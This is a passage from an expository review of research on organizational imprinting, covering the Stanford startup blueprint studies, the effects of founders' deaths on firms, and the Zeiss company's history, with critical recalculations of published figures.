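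The departures were concentrated among the most senior employees, whom the researchers describe as a disenchanted "old guard". This could make a change hard to reverse, because the firm loses the people who could have taught new recruits the founder's approach.

Turnover also seemed to depend on the kind of change. It was especially high in firms that dropped commitment or star for a combination outside the five, while firms that dropped them for engineering seemed to lose fewer people. That would fit the idea that a coherent set of practices is worth more than a mixture, but only two firms moved from commitment or star to engineering. The estimate for a move from star to bureaucracy comes from one firm, as does the finding that a move from bureaucracy to engineering reduced turnover.

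Turnover could also have caused the blueprint changes. The researchers knew that a blueprint had changed by the interview in 1994 or 1995, but not when. A firm that lost many people in 1992 might have adopted new personnel policies in 1993 to stop the losses, and it would look the same in these data as a firm whose new policies drove people out.

### Failure, stock-market listing and market value

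The 2006 paper by Hannan and colleagues avoids this timing problem by relating changes made before the interviews to what happened to the firms afterwards. It also compares the effects of adopting a new blueprint with those of another disruptive event, hiring a chief executive from outside the company. If blueprints are central to how employees understand a company, changing one should do more damage than replacing the chief executive.

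Most of the companies that disappeared had not failed. Seventy were acquired, and some of these acquisitions made the owners rich. The researchers therefore used press and analysts' reports to rate each acquisition from 1 (abject failure) to 5 (acclaimed success), without looking at the firm's blueprint. They counted 29 failures: 7 companies that closed, 11 that vanished without a trace, and 11 whose acquisitions were rated 1 or 2. The analysis covers the 154 firms with complete information on blueprints, 28 of which failed.

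The table converts the published coefficients into comparisons with firms that had neither changed their blueprint nor hired an outsider. The failure rate is the hazard, the rate at which firms still operating fail. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| What the firm had changed | Firms | Failure rate | Rate of stock-market listing | Monthly growth in market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
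| Blueprint only | 33 | 3.3 times* | 0.6 times | 5% lower* |
| Outsider as chief executive only | 18 | 0.9 times | 1.6 times | 1% lower |
| Both | 42 | 3.1 times* | 1.4 times | 3% lower* |

Changing the blueprint roughly tripled the failure rate, whether or not an outsider had taken over. The coefficient is 1.18, and e^1.18 is about 3.3. This estimate is rough because there were only 28 failures. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 9 times the failure rate without a change.

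The result for outsiders is even less certain, because only 18 firms had hired one without also changing their blueprint. The confidence interval runs from about one-sixth of the normal failure rate to nearly five times that rate. Hannan and colleagues conclude that an outsider alone had no appreciable effect. That fits the estimate, but the interval is wide enough that hiring an outsider could be as dangerous as changing the blueprint.

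Neither change had a clear effect on whether a firm went public through an initial public offering (IPO), but the founder's original blueprint did seem to matter. Firms that began with the commitment blueprint reached an IPO at about three times the rate of those that began with the engineering blueprint. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* presented this as a surprise, since people usually associate the commitment blueprint with large companies in stable industries.

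None of the commitment firms failed, but there were only 11 of them. If 28 failures had fallen at random among the 154 firms, a group of 11 would have had none about one time in ten. The test statistic of −22.5 in the published table is so extreme because it comes from estimating a failure rate for a group with no failures, not because the result is almost certain.

### The valuation gap

Hannan and colleagues studied monthly changes in market value, the total worth of a company's shares, at 42 firms that went public after the interviews. Firms that had changed only their blueprint grew about 5% a month more slowly than those that had changed neither blueprint nor chief executive. Compounding this difference over three years (1.05^36 is about 5.8), they concluded that a firm with a stable blueprint would be worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical firm that had changed its blueprint.

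That calculation assumes that each month's gap carries over fully to the next. In the researchers' own equation it does not. The equation predicts the logarithm of a firm's value from 0.98 times the logarithm of its value a month earlier, so 2% of any existing gap disappears every month while the changed blueprint adds another 0.05. After 36 months the gap in logarithms is

0.05 × (1 − 0.98^36) / (1 − 0.98) ≈ 1.29

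and e^1.29 is about 3.6. The stable firm would be worth about 3.6 times as much, not 5.8 times.

The researchers treated 0.98 as effectively 1. The difference hardly matters over one month, but over 36 months it removes more than a third of the ratio. The figure of 3.6 is approximate because the published coefficients are rounded, and unrounded values could give anything from about 2.9 to 4.7. Sampling error matters more, since the 95% confidence interval for the monthly effect implies a ratio anywhere from 1.4 to more than 9.

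The simpler claims have spread beyond the original paper. In a summary for Stanford's business school, Rigoglioso (2007) reported that firms that changed their blueprint had valuations "nearly six times lower" and that bureaucratic and autocratic models lead to the highest failure rates. But in the 2006 estimates, firms that began as bureaucracies failed at a slightly lower rate than engineering firms, and neither the bureaucratic nor the autocratic model differed significantly from the engineering model.

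In the paper's detailed results, appointing an outsider did not by itself make a significant difference to growth in market value. Growth was clearly lower only where the blueprint had changed too. The abstract states that appointing an outsider depressed growth, so it needs a similar correction.

### Did changing the blueprint cause the failures?

A company might change how it manages people because it is already in trouble, and then fail because of the trouble rather than the change. Hannan told Rigoglioso that firms often change how they manage employees to cut costs, and her article adds that investors sometimes press for tighter control when money is short.

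Hannan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a hidden cause, but they offer some evidence against one. When they tried to predict which firms would change, only industry, revenue and age were significant, and they said their analyses took all three into account. In the earlier work on turnover, controlling for layoffs, legal disputes and financial turmoil did not weaken the effect of a new blueprint. They also searched the interviews for why each firm changed and found no consistent pattern.

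These replies help, but the researchers had only a crude measure of financial trouble. They found no revenue figures for 32% of the monthly observations and entered zero instead. Even accurate revenue figures would not have shown how much cash a startup had left. Two firms with the same sales can have very different amounts of cash if one has just raised money.

Their most interesting reply is that if blueprint change were only a sign of a weak company, investors should have noticed the weakness and paid less from the start. But blueprint change was unrelated to a firm's value on its first day of trading, though it predicted slower growth afterwards.

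The same reasoning also counts against their own explanation. If a new blueprint had already disrupted the company and driven out experienced staff, investors should have noticed that as well. The argument also concerns only firms that were healthy enough to go public, so we can't learn much from it about the failures. The association between a changed blueprint and later failure is fairly convincing, but how much of it is causal remains uncertain.

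### Founders' memories and missing firms

Founders may also have misremembered their original blueprint to fit what their company became. The researchers' main answer is the finding on overhead. If people had adjusted their stories to fit the present, chief executives' descriptions of the present should have matched overhead better than founders' descriptions of the past, but they matched it less well. In 82% of the firms in the 1996 study, different people described the founding and dated the personnel practices. The patterns were no stronger in older firms, where memories had had longer to change, and some founders admitted that their original ideas had been naïve.

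These replies don't rule out that chief executives may have described the company they wanted to create, while founders inferred their original intentions from the company that existed. Then the founders' accounts would fit the company's present form better than the chief executives' accounts, even if the founders' original ideas had no influence. An interview or business plan from the first year could settle the matter. The researchers collected some original business plans, but their measure of blueprints comes from the later interviews.

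The sample also leaves out every firm that failed before the researchers could find it. Baron and colleagues tried to limit this problem by oversampling young firms, and they found no noticeable differences between the youngest firms and the rest. They also pointed out that the sample was not limited to stable survivors, since within two years of the first interviews, 7 of the original 100 firms had closed or left the area and another 14 had merged or been bought.

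The missing firms still matter, especially if the main finding is correct and changing a blueprint triples the risk of failure. Firms that changed early would then be more likely to have failed before 1994, so the firms left to interview would include too many that had kept their founder's ideas. Part of the 60% match would come from this selection. The same bias could make change look safer than it was, because the firms that failed soonest after changing would never have entered the sample.

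### Years, not decades

The typical firm was six years old at the first interviews, so the study can show that founders' ideas remained visible after about six years, and after ten or slightly more for the oldest firms. The researchers followed the companies until 2001 but did not use a new measure of blueprints in their final analysis, so a firm they classed as stable in 1995 could have changed completely in 1998 without being reclassified.

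The study's timing also limits what it shows about imprinting. Most of the interviews took place before the technology boom of the late 1990s and the crash that began in 2000. Those events affected which firms later failed, but the interviews could not show whether a blueprint would survive them.

For most of these firms, the change in conditions was their own growth. Hannan told Rigoglioso that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company gets larger, but that switching to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. A commitment firm that kept its blueprint as it grew from 15 people to 300 might therefore be showing an imprint, or it might equally have made a sensible judgment that changing was not worth the risk.

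By the researchers' wider count, 75 of 156 firms took that risk and changed their blueprint before the interviews. Even if all 28 recorded failures were among those 75 firms, more than 60% of the 75 would not have failed by June 2001.

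## What remains when founders leave or die

A founder still ran many of the Stanford firms at the time of the interviews, which makes it hard to separate an imprint from the founder's daily influence. Some researchers ask whether jobs and executive teams keep the shape their first holders gave them after those people leave. Others use founders' deaths to measure how much a firm's sales and employment depended on the founder personally.

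*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) gives the example of a small restaurant whose founder chooses the location, the menu and the first staff. If the founder contributes only those decisions, someone else can run the restaurant equally well after the founder is gone. But if customers came for the founder's cooking, they may drift away even though the menu stays the same for years. The founder would then have left a lasting mark on the restaurant and still taken most of its value with them.

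### The first person in a job

Diane Burton, who worked on the Stanford study, and Christine Beckman argued in 2007 that the first person to hold a job leaves a "position imprint", a lasting effect on what colleagues expect of later holders. They measured the first holder's background by the areas of business, such as finance or sales, in which that person had worked. They then asked whether that background was typical for the job, whether each successor shared it, and how quickly successors left.

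Suppose a software company's first head of sales was an engineer. Colleagues get used to a head of sales who can answer technical questions and sketch a new feature for a customer. The next one has spent twenty years in sales and would seem well qualified at any other company, but keeps disappointing colleagues who expect an engineer's skills.

Burton and Beckman's results are consistent with this. Turnover was lowest among successors whose background was both typical for the job and similar to the first holder's. When the first holder had an unusual background, successors tended to leave sooner, whatever their own background. But matching the first holder reduced turnover even for people whose background was unusual for the job. The company's own history seemed to matter more than outside expectations for the job.

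Differences in turnover can also make the imprint self-sustaining. If half of the software company's new sales heads are engineers, and engineers stay four years on average while the others stay two, an engineer will hold the job two-thirds of the time. The pattern would be reversed at a company whose first head of sales came from sales, even if it recruited from the same applicants.

The longer tenure of successors who resemble a job's first holder is better evidence of imprinting than a match between a founder's ideas and a chief executive's, because the person who shaped the job no longer holds it. However, the founder who created the job may still be the successor's boss. The company may also sell a product so technical that an engineer is the best person to sell it, in which case the original reason for hiring one still applies. It would help to study whether successors who resembled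 the first holder still lasted longer in jobs whose work had changed at a known date.

### Founding teams and later executives

Beckman and Burton (2008) also studied whole executive teams, in *Founding the Future*. They found that initial conditions, including the founders' earlier business experience, constrained how the team developed between founding and the stock-market listing. This is evidence against the idea that teams that begin very differently gradually become alike because every growing company needs the same mix of managers at the same stage. One possible reason is that people recruit people they know and are best at judging skills they have themselves. Three engineers might hire a fourth engineer quickly but take two years to find a good head of marketing.

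Some of that continuity could come from founders who stayed on the team. But a company's line of business can apparently last even when many of its early managers are replaced. Becker and Hvide describe work by Kaplan and others on 156 fast-growing companies that eventually went public. Almost none changed its line of business between receiving venture funding and listing its shares, although the managers changed quite often. This sample leaves out companies that failed before a listing, and successful companies have little reason to change what they sell.

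*The persistence of founder influence* (Nelson, 2003) compares companies led by a founder at their stock-market listing with companies led by someone else. It examines whether their ownership and governance differed and how investors reacted to the founder-led ones. Founders who remained chief executive had more influence, but despite the paper's title, this tells us little about what survives a founder's departure.

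### Norwegian founders who died

A resignation may be a sign of trouble in the company, but the timing of a death usually depends much less on how the business is doing. Economists therefore treat deaths as natural experiments, which are events that researchers don't control but that resemble random assignment.

Becker and Hvide used records of companies founded in Norway between 1999 and 2007 that had at least one employee in their first year. They defined a founder as anyone who initially owned more than half of the shares. In 205 of the 16,127 companies with such a founder, the founder died by the end of 2010. They matched each of these 205 with a similar company, started in the same year, whose founder had been about as likely to die but had lived. They estimated that likelihood from characteristics at the founding, such as the founder's age, wealth and education. Then they compared how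 the two groups' performance changed after the death.

One or two years later, the companies that had lost their founder were about 13 percentage points less likely to be active than the comparison group. After three to five years the gap was 14 points. Average sales were about 51% lower than they would otherwise have been. The gap tended to widen, with no sign of the recovery that Becker and Hvide had expected to follow an initial dip.

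The companies that lost a founder and the others had performed about equally well up to the year before the death, which is evidence against the idea that the founder's illness had already damaged the business. Part of the explanation is probably that heirs closed healthy companies they did not want to run. But 20% of the companies that lost a founder went bankrupt, compared with 10% of the others, and bankruptcy in Norway is rarely voluntary.

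Their published article, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), studies nearly 1,500 deaths. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the larger sample covers 73,000 companies founded up to 2015 and counts anyone with at least 10% of the initial shares as an entrepreneur. The deaths harmed small startups mostly through closure, while larger ones mostly survived but grew less, with sales about 60% lower on average.

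The two versions differ on how long a company seems to depend on its founder. In the 2015 paper, the harm was clear in companies up to seven years old and in those with up to eight employees, but not in the oldest or largest fifth. In the later, much larger sample, companies more than eight years old also suffered a severe and lasting fall in sales. The later result deserves more weight, but even these older companies are young compared with most large employers.

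The effect may be reversed for established companies. Becker and Hvide cite a 1985 study by Johnson and others of 53 listed American companies that lost a senior manager. Share prices fell on average when a chief executive died but rose when the chief executive was also the founder, apparently because investors thought some founders had stayed too long.

### The founder or the shock

The sudden death of any chief executive could harm a small company, so Becker and Hvide compared 142 deaths of chief executives who were founders with 114 deaths of chief executives who were not. The founders' deaths harmed their companies much more.

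A weakness of this comparison is that the founders also owned at least half of their companies, so their deaths passed the shares to heirs just as the company lost its manager. Becker and Hvide therefore looked at deaths in the chief executive's immediate family as well, which leave both the manager and the owner in place. These deaths, too, did more harm in companies run by founders, which suggests that the founder's attention to the business matters in itself. The damage from founders' own deaths was concentrated in companies where the founder had worked, rather than only supplied money.

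A planned departure would probably do less harm. A founder who retires can introduce a successor to customers and explain why the company does things as it does. In the Stanford study, hiring an outside chief executive had no clear effect on failure by itself, although the estimate was very imprecise. Earlier studies of succession reached different conclusions about whether it helps or harms, as Haveman and Khaire (2004) pointed out in *Survival beyond succession?*. They expected the answer to depend partly on the founder's ideological zeal and managerial role. The Norwegian estimates are therefore best read as the harm from losing a founder without warning, which may be much greater than the harm from an ordinary retirement.

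### Early employees in the United States

Founders are only part of a company's first team. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, used American payroll and tax records to study everyone who worked for a startup in its first year. In corporations, they counted people as founders if they were present from the first quarter and among the three highest paid. In sole proprietorships, they counted the owner and the two highest-paid employees. Everyone else from the first year was an "early joiner". Their example of an early joiner is Marissa Mayer, who joined Google as a junior programmer in 1999 and became the lead architect of its home page.

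About 25,000 startups lost exactly one member of their first team, aged 60 or under, within six years of opening. Choi and colleagues paired each with a startup that matched it in age, industry, state, legal form, the number of first-team members still working there and those members' average age.

They measured growth as

(Yₜ − Y₀) / [½(Yₜ + Y₀)]

where Y₀ is employment or revenue in the year of the death and Yₜ is its value in year t. A company that grows from 10 employees to 12 scores 0.18. One that closes scores −2, whatever unit the researchers use.

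The Norwegian estimates do not have this advantage. A closed company has zero sales, and zero has no logarithm. Becker and Hvide's 2015 paper uses logarithms and enters zero for closed companies. According to Choi and colleagues, the 2022 article uses a transformation that behaves much like a logarithm but accepts zeros. With either method, the closure of a company with a million kroner in sales counts about twice as much if sales are recorded in kroner as if they are recorded in thousands of kroner. Choi and colleagues used the same transformation in an earlier draft and replaced it because of this concern. The choice of units does not affect the Norwegian survival figures, but it makes the 51% and 60% falls in sales less certain than they look.

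The American effects are smaller but still large for founders. The table's figures for founders and early joiners cover startups that were less than six years old when the person died.

| Who died | Employment | Revenue | Employment, surviving firms only | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 25% lower | 29% lower | 6.9% lower | At least ten years |
| Early joiner | 6% lower | 6% lower | 3.5% lower | At least ten years |
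| Employee who joined in the second year | Temporary fall | Temporary fall | | No clear effect after five years |

Much of the founder effect comes from closures. Choi and colleagues found that startups were about 26% more likely to close within a year of losing a founder, and 2% more likely after losing an early joiner. Among startups that survived, a founder's death reduced employment only about twice as much as an early joiner's.

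In Norway, Becker and Hvide found no significant effect when an employee who owned a minority share of the company died. This may still be consistent with the American result, since a 6% effect would be very hard to detect with only a few hundred deaths.

The contrast between first-year and second-year employees is especially relevant to imprinting. If a company's first year is a sensitive period, the people who were there should matter in a way that later recruits do not, and the results fit that prediction. But first-year employees have also worked at the company longer by the time they die, and those who remain tend to have earned more before they joined, because lower earners leave sooner. A better test would compare people with the same length of service and similar earlier pay.

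### Why the loss might last

Choi and colleagues attribute the loss to "organization capital", the norms, routines and tacit knowledge that distinguish one company from another. They think early team members carry some of it in their heads, so a replacement cannot simply take it over. Several comparisons support this. An early joiner's death reduced employment much more in startups with five or fewer of the first team remaining, where each person would hold a larger share of the knowledge. The effect was about twice as large in industries that sell mainly to businesses or government, which depend more on relationships with particular customers. It also grew with the company's age, from 6% in startups under six years old to 10% in those aged six to eleven.

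If this explanation is right, part of what a company acquires at its founding remains with particular people, and the company loses it as they leave.

But the gap can last even if the company recovers the lost knowledge. Consider two identical startups that each grow by 20% a year. One loses an employee, stops growing for four months, then finds a perfect replacement and resumes growing at the same rate. Ten years later it will still be about 6% smaller than the other, because 1.2^(1/3) is about 1.06. A short interruption could therefore produce the whole early-joiner effect.

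The quick recovery after a second-year employee's death counts against this, since that death should interrupt growth too. The Norwegian pattern is also harder to explain as a single interruption, because the gap widened. The case that knowledge or ability stays in the person is therefore strongest for founders who own and run their companies. For early employees, it is plausible but less well supported.

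None of these figures measures whether a company kept its founder's ideas. Sales could halve in a company that followed the founder's practices exactly, or double in one that abandoned them. The death studies test whether the founder's contribution to performance can outlast the founder, while the studies of jobs and teams test whether an early structure survives changes of people, and a company could easily show one without the other.

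### Companies that stop changing

A founder might block change out of attachment to the original plan, or might be the only person able to push a change through. Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, tested these possibilities with government records on American startups. They found that startups generally became less likely to change after a founder left, and they used premature deaths to estimate how much of this the loss itself caused. Knowledge at Wharton reports that startups were about 50% less likely to change after losing a founder, especially if the loss came during a recession or a period of economic uncertainty.

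In the Stanford study, by contrast, blueprints changed far more often in companies where someone else had replaced the founder as chief executive. The results may differ since boards often replace founders because they want change, and a death involves no such decision. The two studies may also concern different things, as a company can formalize its hiring without altering its business.

Kim and Kim's result complicates the usual test for an imprint, which is whether a feature outlasts its founder. The feature might survive because the organization has absorbed it, or because nobody left in the company can organize a change. In an article by Murray for Rice University's business school, one of the researchers says that founders take with them capabilities the company would need to change direction. The company would then keep the founder's plan without anyone believing in it, which is closer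 to inertia than to a culture passed from one member to the next. If the feature disappears quickly once a capable new leader arrives with money to spend, it probably lasted only because change had been too difficult.

Managers can use a dead founder's name to support something new. *Enrolling Deceased Founders in Times of Change or Discontinuity* (2025) notes that several studies have considered how leaders draw on founder figures to promote change. A company may therefore quote its founder often and still have kept very little of what the founder did.

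### The employees who leave next

A founder's departure can also remove the people who would have passed on the founder's ways. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses linked records of employers and employees, with a particular focus on founders' premature deaths. Founder departures significantly increased employee turnover, especially among employees who had worked with the founder longer or were of the same sex as the founder.

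Higher turnover alone might do little harm to a founder's culture. In the earlier calculation of how traits fade, a company with 20% annual turnover and a fidelity of 0.9 loses 2% of a founding trait's excess each year. If turnover doubled to 40% for one year, it would lose 4% that year. But if the employees who left were the ones who had taught newcomers, fidelity might fall too. With 40% turnover and a fidelity of 0.5, the trait would lose 20% of its excess that year.

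These numbers are only illustrative, but the working paper gives some reason to worry about the second case, since employees who had worked with the founder longest were especially likely to leave. The effect on turnover was also stronger in older and larger startups. A founder who stays ten years may have more time to establish a way of working, but may also leave behind more people who do not want to continue it without them.

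## Organizations followed over decades and centuries

A company whose founder left five years ago usually still employs people who knew the founder. To learn what lasts after those people have gone too, researchers need archives, and few organizations have kept papers from their first year. The German optical company Zeiss has. Carl Zeiss opened it in the town of Jena in 1846 to make microscopes, and Markus Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*, used its files to follow it as far as 1990. (He is not the Becker who studied founders' deaths in Norway.)

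### Precision and calculation at Zeiss

Becker traces the company's lasting features to the ideas that every part should be made with high precision and that lenses should be designed by scientific calculation instead of trial and error. The Stanford researchers had to rely on founders' memories, but Zeiss left some evidence from the time. In 1846 he complained that the questions in his licensing examination lacked mathematical precision, and in a letter of 1855 he described his aversion to the trial and error common among lens makers.

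He enforced precision in person. On one of his daily rounds, around 1885, he tested some microscope stands that a worker had made, told the man to carry them to the anvil, and smashed them one after another with a hammer. The worker left the company.

Learning to calculate lenses took Zeiss much longer. In 1850 he asked a local mathematician, F.W. Barfuß, to work out a theory of lens design, but Barfuß died four years later without finding one. Zeiss tried again in 1865 with Ernst Abbe, a physicist at the University of Jena, who joined the company the next year. By 1872 Abbe had a theory that let the company calculate a lens before grinding the glass. Abbe became a co-owner in 1876 and led the company after Zeiss died in 1888.

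In Becker's account, these two ideas shaped the company's practices, products and structure for about a century. Abbe set up separate offices for calculation, drawing and measurement, and later managers added more. The two calculation offices of 1899 had become five by 1943. Abbe chose new products that could build on the company's existing scientific results. He also did scientific work while reorganizing the factory and running the business, and later managers had similarly broad jobs. Department heads had to be scientists but also looked after manufacturing and marketing.

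The company began in 1846 with each worker building a complete microscope. That arrangement disappeared between 1872 and 1889, while the workforce grew from fewer than 40 people to more than 350. A standard of workmanship survived from the founding, as did an ambition that took 26 years to fulfil. Most of the lasting structure came from Abbe, who arrived when the company was 20 years old.

Becker therefore treats Abbe's early years as a second sensitive period, which Marquis and Tilcsik's definition allows. Part of his reason is that Abbe's discovery broke so sharply with earlier practice, but this comes close to identifying the sensitive period by the same change whose persistence he wants to explain. His better reasons are that the company was small at the time and the whole industry was at an early stage. An observer in 1872 could have noticed both without knowing what would last.

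### Teaching, example and written rules

The Zeiss files show in unusual detail how the two men passed on their methods. In 1847 Zeiss hired his first worker, August Löber, who shared his zeal for exactness. Abbe later called Löber the direct or indirect teacher of all the company's optical workers.

Abbe trained managers just as intensively. He questioned one of them, Max Fischer, about his work for two hours a day for two years, including how each business letter would affect its recipient. He stopped only when he was convinced that Fischer would act as he himself would. In the earlier calculation of how traits fade, this corresponds to higher fidelity among the people who later taught everyone else. Other managers of Fischer's generation took Abbe as their model without so much instruction. One of them, Straubel, explained his involvement in every part of the business by saying "that is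 Abbe's spirit".

Abbe transferred the company to a foundation in 1891 and also wrote the foundation's statutes, which eventually ran to 122 paragraphs. They require at least one scientific expert on the management board and limit the company to fields that link technology closely with science. They also forbid it to take a stake in other kinds of business, even as an investment. A version updated in 2004 is still in force.

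People defended these rules under pressure. In 1933 the Nazi administration ordered changes that would give wide powers to a party loyalist. The managers formally complained, even though the leading local Nazi had threatened them with a concentration camp. The regime imposed some of the changes, and the company reversed all of them as soon as the regime fell.

But the statutes also make the case harder to interpret, because a rule still in force can explain why scientists sit on the board without any imprint. To find out whether anything besides the rules has lasted, we have to look at what happened where they stopped applying.

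### One company in two economies

The division of Zeiss after the Second World War provided such a test. American troops reached Jena in April 1945 but had to leave it to the Soviet army that July. They took 77 of the most important Zeiss employees to the American zone, where the employees started a second Zeiss company from nothing. The Jena company stayed in what became East Germany, and the state nationalized it in 1948 and suspended the statutes. One company then operated in a market economy and the other in a planned one until they merged after German reunification in 1990.

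Both companies set up offices for calculation, for development (the new name for drawing) and for measurement. The western managers had to work largely from memory because the company's technical drawings and patent documents had disappeared. Their success suggests that the structure persisted through people rather than documents. However, those people had spent years in the old company, so the similarity in the late 1940s shows only that experienced staff rebuilt what they knew. To show that the new organization could pass the structure on, the structure would have to last several decades, through nearly complete turnover.

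The most quoted evidence from the later period comes from the economists Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander. Four decades after the split, the two companies still patented in the same classes of technology, with a correlation of 0.93. Becker calls this astonishingly high, but two unrelated optical companies might also have a high correlation. Suppose two such companies divide their patents among five classes as follows.

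| Class of technology | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Lenses and optical systems | 60% | 50% |
| Measurement | 20% | 10% |
| Photography | 10% | 20% |
| Medical instruments | 5% | 10% |
| Other | 5% | 10% |

The correlation between these invented columns is also 0.93, although the companies differ by a factor of two in every class except the largest. The correlation is high almost entirely because both make lenses. Similarity between the two Zeiss companies would be evidence of an inheritance from Abbe only if they resembled each other more than either resembled an unrelated optical manufacturer. They may also have become more alike after 1945 by following each other's work.

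The eastern company's board provides a cleaner test. The rule requiring a scientist no longer applied to the company after 1948, but it kept one in top management until its last years, several decades later. However, the East German government might well have wanted a scientist in charge anyway, because it depended heavily on the Jena company, which in 1987 had 4,100 people in research, nearly 5% of all the research and development staff in the country's industry.

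The way Zeiss organized research is probably the best evidence for an imprint. From the mid-1890s, the heads of its product departments were responsible for developing, making and selling their products. Many other companies set up central research departments between the wars, but Zeiss did not. When it planned central units in the 1940s, companies elsewhere were moving back towards separate divisions. The western company then restored the old departments alongside some central units and kept this arrangement until mid-1966, about 70 years after the departments were first given these responsibilities. Other companies chose differently in the same periods, which counts against the idea that Zeiss simply did what suited the times.

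Precision and calculation are weaker evidence of imprinting, although they have lasted longer. In Abbe's day some competitors advertised that their microscopes were not built like those from Jena, so his method was a real choice. Today any new company making lenses for printing computer chips would need extreme precision and would calculate every design. The original reasons for both ideas have grown stronger since 1846. Zeiss and Abbe may simply have been right early, in which case their successors would have had to adopt the same methods even if nobody had taught them.

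Some evidence suggests that the company gave up money for its principles. Abbe insisted on maximum precision when military customers wanted something cheaper and easier to carry. His successor, Siegfried Czapski, explained that a new product's expected profit mattered less than the chance to use and extend the company's scientific skills. The company may have lost money by holding to Abbe's ideas, or this may have been a good long-term strategy. We would need to compare its profits with a similar competitor's to tell which.

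### Founders who bring habits from an earlier job

Zeiss opened his workshop with his own ideas, but many founders bring a way of working they learned from an employer. Lawyers, for example, often leave one firm to set up another. In *Organizational genealogies and the persistence of gender inequality*, Phillips (2005) studied this among Silicon Valley law firms. He proposed that founders take routines and experiences from the old firm, including its ideas about which jobs women do. The positions women held in the old firm should then affect women's chances of advancement in the new one.

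This design has a great advantage over the history of a single company because the new firms shared a profession and region but came from different parent firms. The general treatment of women lawyers at the time therefore can't easily explain the differences among them. The founders also passed on a routine more than they created one, since it existed before their firms did.

But lawyers choose where they work. Someone who thinks that women make poor partners might join a firm that has none and later start a similar one. The two firms would resemble each other because of the founder's opinions, even if the founder had learned nothing at the first. Founders also often stay to run their firms. Comparing lawyers who left the same parent firm before and after it began promoting women would be more convincing.

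A feature can fade over several generations of firms even if each new firm strongly resembles its parent. If each new firm kept 70% of its parent's difference from the average firm, for example, only 34% of the original difference would be left after three generations (0.7³ = 0.343), and about 12% after six.

Selection could make inherited routines last longer than this. Phillips (2002), in *A genealogical approach to organizational life chances*, studied records of Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996 and found that when a member of one firm left to found another, the transfer of resources and routines reduced the parent's chances of survival and improved the new firm's. If firms that inherit more live longer, the firms still operating after 20 years will resemble their parents more closely than the full set of new firms did, even if each firm gradually loses what it inherited.

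McEvily and colleagues' study of Nashville law firms from 1933 to 1978 relates the contacts that lawyers made early in their careers to the later growth of their firms. The sensitive period is therefore in the lawyer's life rather than the firm's. The imprint is carried by a personal network, which a firm could lose when the lawyer retires, even if it taught its routines well to new recruits.

Ahn and Greve's *Cultural Spawning* examines how whole cultures transfer from founders' former employers to their startups. The transfer is bound to be selective, since founders can choose what to repeat. Some leave because they dislike how their employer does things. If a founder forbids long meetings after sitting through them for ten years, the old company has influenced the new one, but the two look less alike. A researcher who measures only resemblance would miss this influence or count it as evidence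 against transfer.

### The place and time of founding

Some of the longest-lasting effects in this literature have little to do with founders. In *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, Marquis compared American banks founded in states that allowed branches with those founded in states that confined a bank to a single office. Banks founded where branching was legal were later more likely to buy other banks, even after Marquis controlled for present conditions. He argues that running several branches taught banks to coordinate separate offices, which they must also do after an acquisition. He and Zhi Huang developed this argument in a 2010 article.

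Legislators made the branching laws, so the personalities of individual founders are unlikely to explain the pattern. The laws' effect also varied with each state's technical infrastructure and wealth.

When one bank buys another, though, only the buyer survives as a separate company. Suppose weak banks in branching states were especially easy to take over, because the buyer could turn each one into a branch. Many banks that were bad at acquisitions would then have disappeared from those states before anyone counted. The remaining banks would buy others more often than banks elsewhere, even if starting in a branching state had taught them nothing.

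In earlier work on American cities, published in 2003, Marquis found a pattern at the level of whole business communities. Large companies in cities where such companies had established themselves before air travel still tended to share board directors with other local companies long after flying had become routine. Newer companies in those cities could simply have copied the local custom, as new construction companies copy the craft form.

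The Paris Opera lies between the two kinds of case. The poet Pierre Perrin founded it in 1669 under a privilege from Louis XIV. Johnson (2007), in *What is organizational imprinting?*, studied only this opera house and dealt mainly with how it acquired its features, so she gives better evidence of how Perrin chose among the elements around him than of whether his choices lasted. The Opera still depends on public money, for example, but that could be because opera is still expensive.

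The table separates the studies by where the proposed imprint came from.

| Study | Feature | Span | Comparison | Proposed carrier | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker | Precision, calculation, structure and products at Zeiss | 1846–1990 | East and West German companies after 1945 | Decisions, teaching, example, statutes | Founder and later partner |
| Johnson | Form of the Paris Opera | Founding in 1669 | None | Founder's dealings with patrons | Founder and surroundings |
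| Phillips | Women's chances in law firms | From parent firm to new firm | New firms with different parents | Founders' routines and experience | Founder's earlier employer |
| McEvily and colleagues | Lawyers' contacts | 1933–1978 | Law firms in one city | Personal networks | Lawyers' early careers |
| Marquis on banks | Readiness to buy other banks | Founding to the time of the study | Banks founded under different state laws | Skill in coordinating offices | Surroundings only |
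| Marquis on cities | Local ties between boards | Decades | Cities that developed before and after air travel | Copying among companies | Surroundings only |

Zeiss is the only case here that combines a founder's own ideas, a span of more than a century and a sharp change of conditions along the way. The studies with better comparison groups mostly concern laws, transport or former employers. So the evidence that founding conditions can matter for decades is stronger than the evidence that founders' personal ideas can.

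### Later layers and fading imprints

An imprint may also last by changing. In *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) observed a social venture, a business with a social purpose, whose founders had left soon after starting it. The members kept the founders' imprint going, while new leaders and outside pressures reshaped it. The original imprint stayed, but its function and expression changed. They call this a "sedimented imprint", after the way new layers of rock form over old ones.

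This fits what happened to unsigned articles at The Economist, and it gives members a larger role than many accounts do. In Becker's reading of the study, people also made changes acceptable by linking them to the original imprint. A reformer might therefore get further by claiming to carry out the founders' wishes than by attacking them.

It is hard to say what has stayed the same in an organization. A charity's founders might give away meals because they want to treat poor people with dignity. Ten years later, a new director might start charging for the meals, arguing that people feel more dignity when they pay. The charity would still be citing its founders' value, but to justify the opposite practice. A researcher could call this a sedimented imprint or the end of the original one. If both descriptions are always available, no observation could count against persistence.

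One remedy would be to give independent readers early and late documents from many charities, with names and slogans removed, and ask them to match those from the same charity. If they did no better than chance, little beyond the founders' vocabulary would have persisted.

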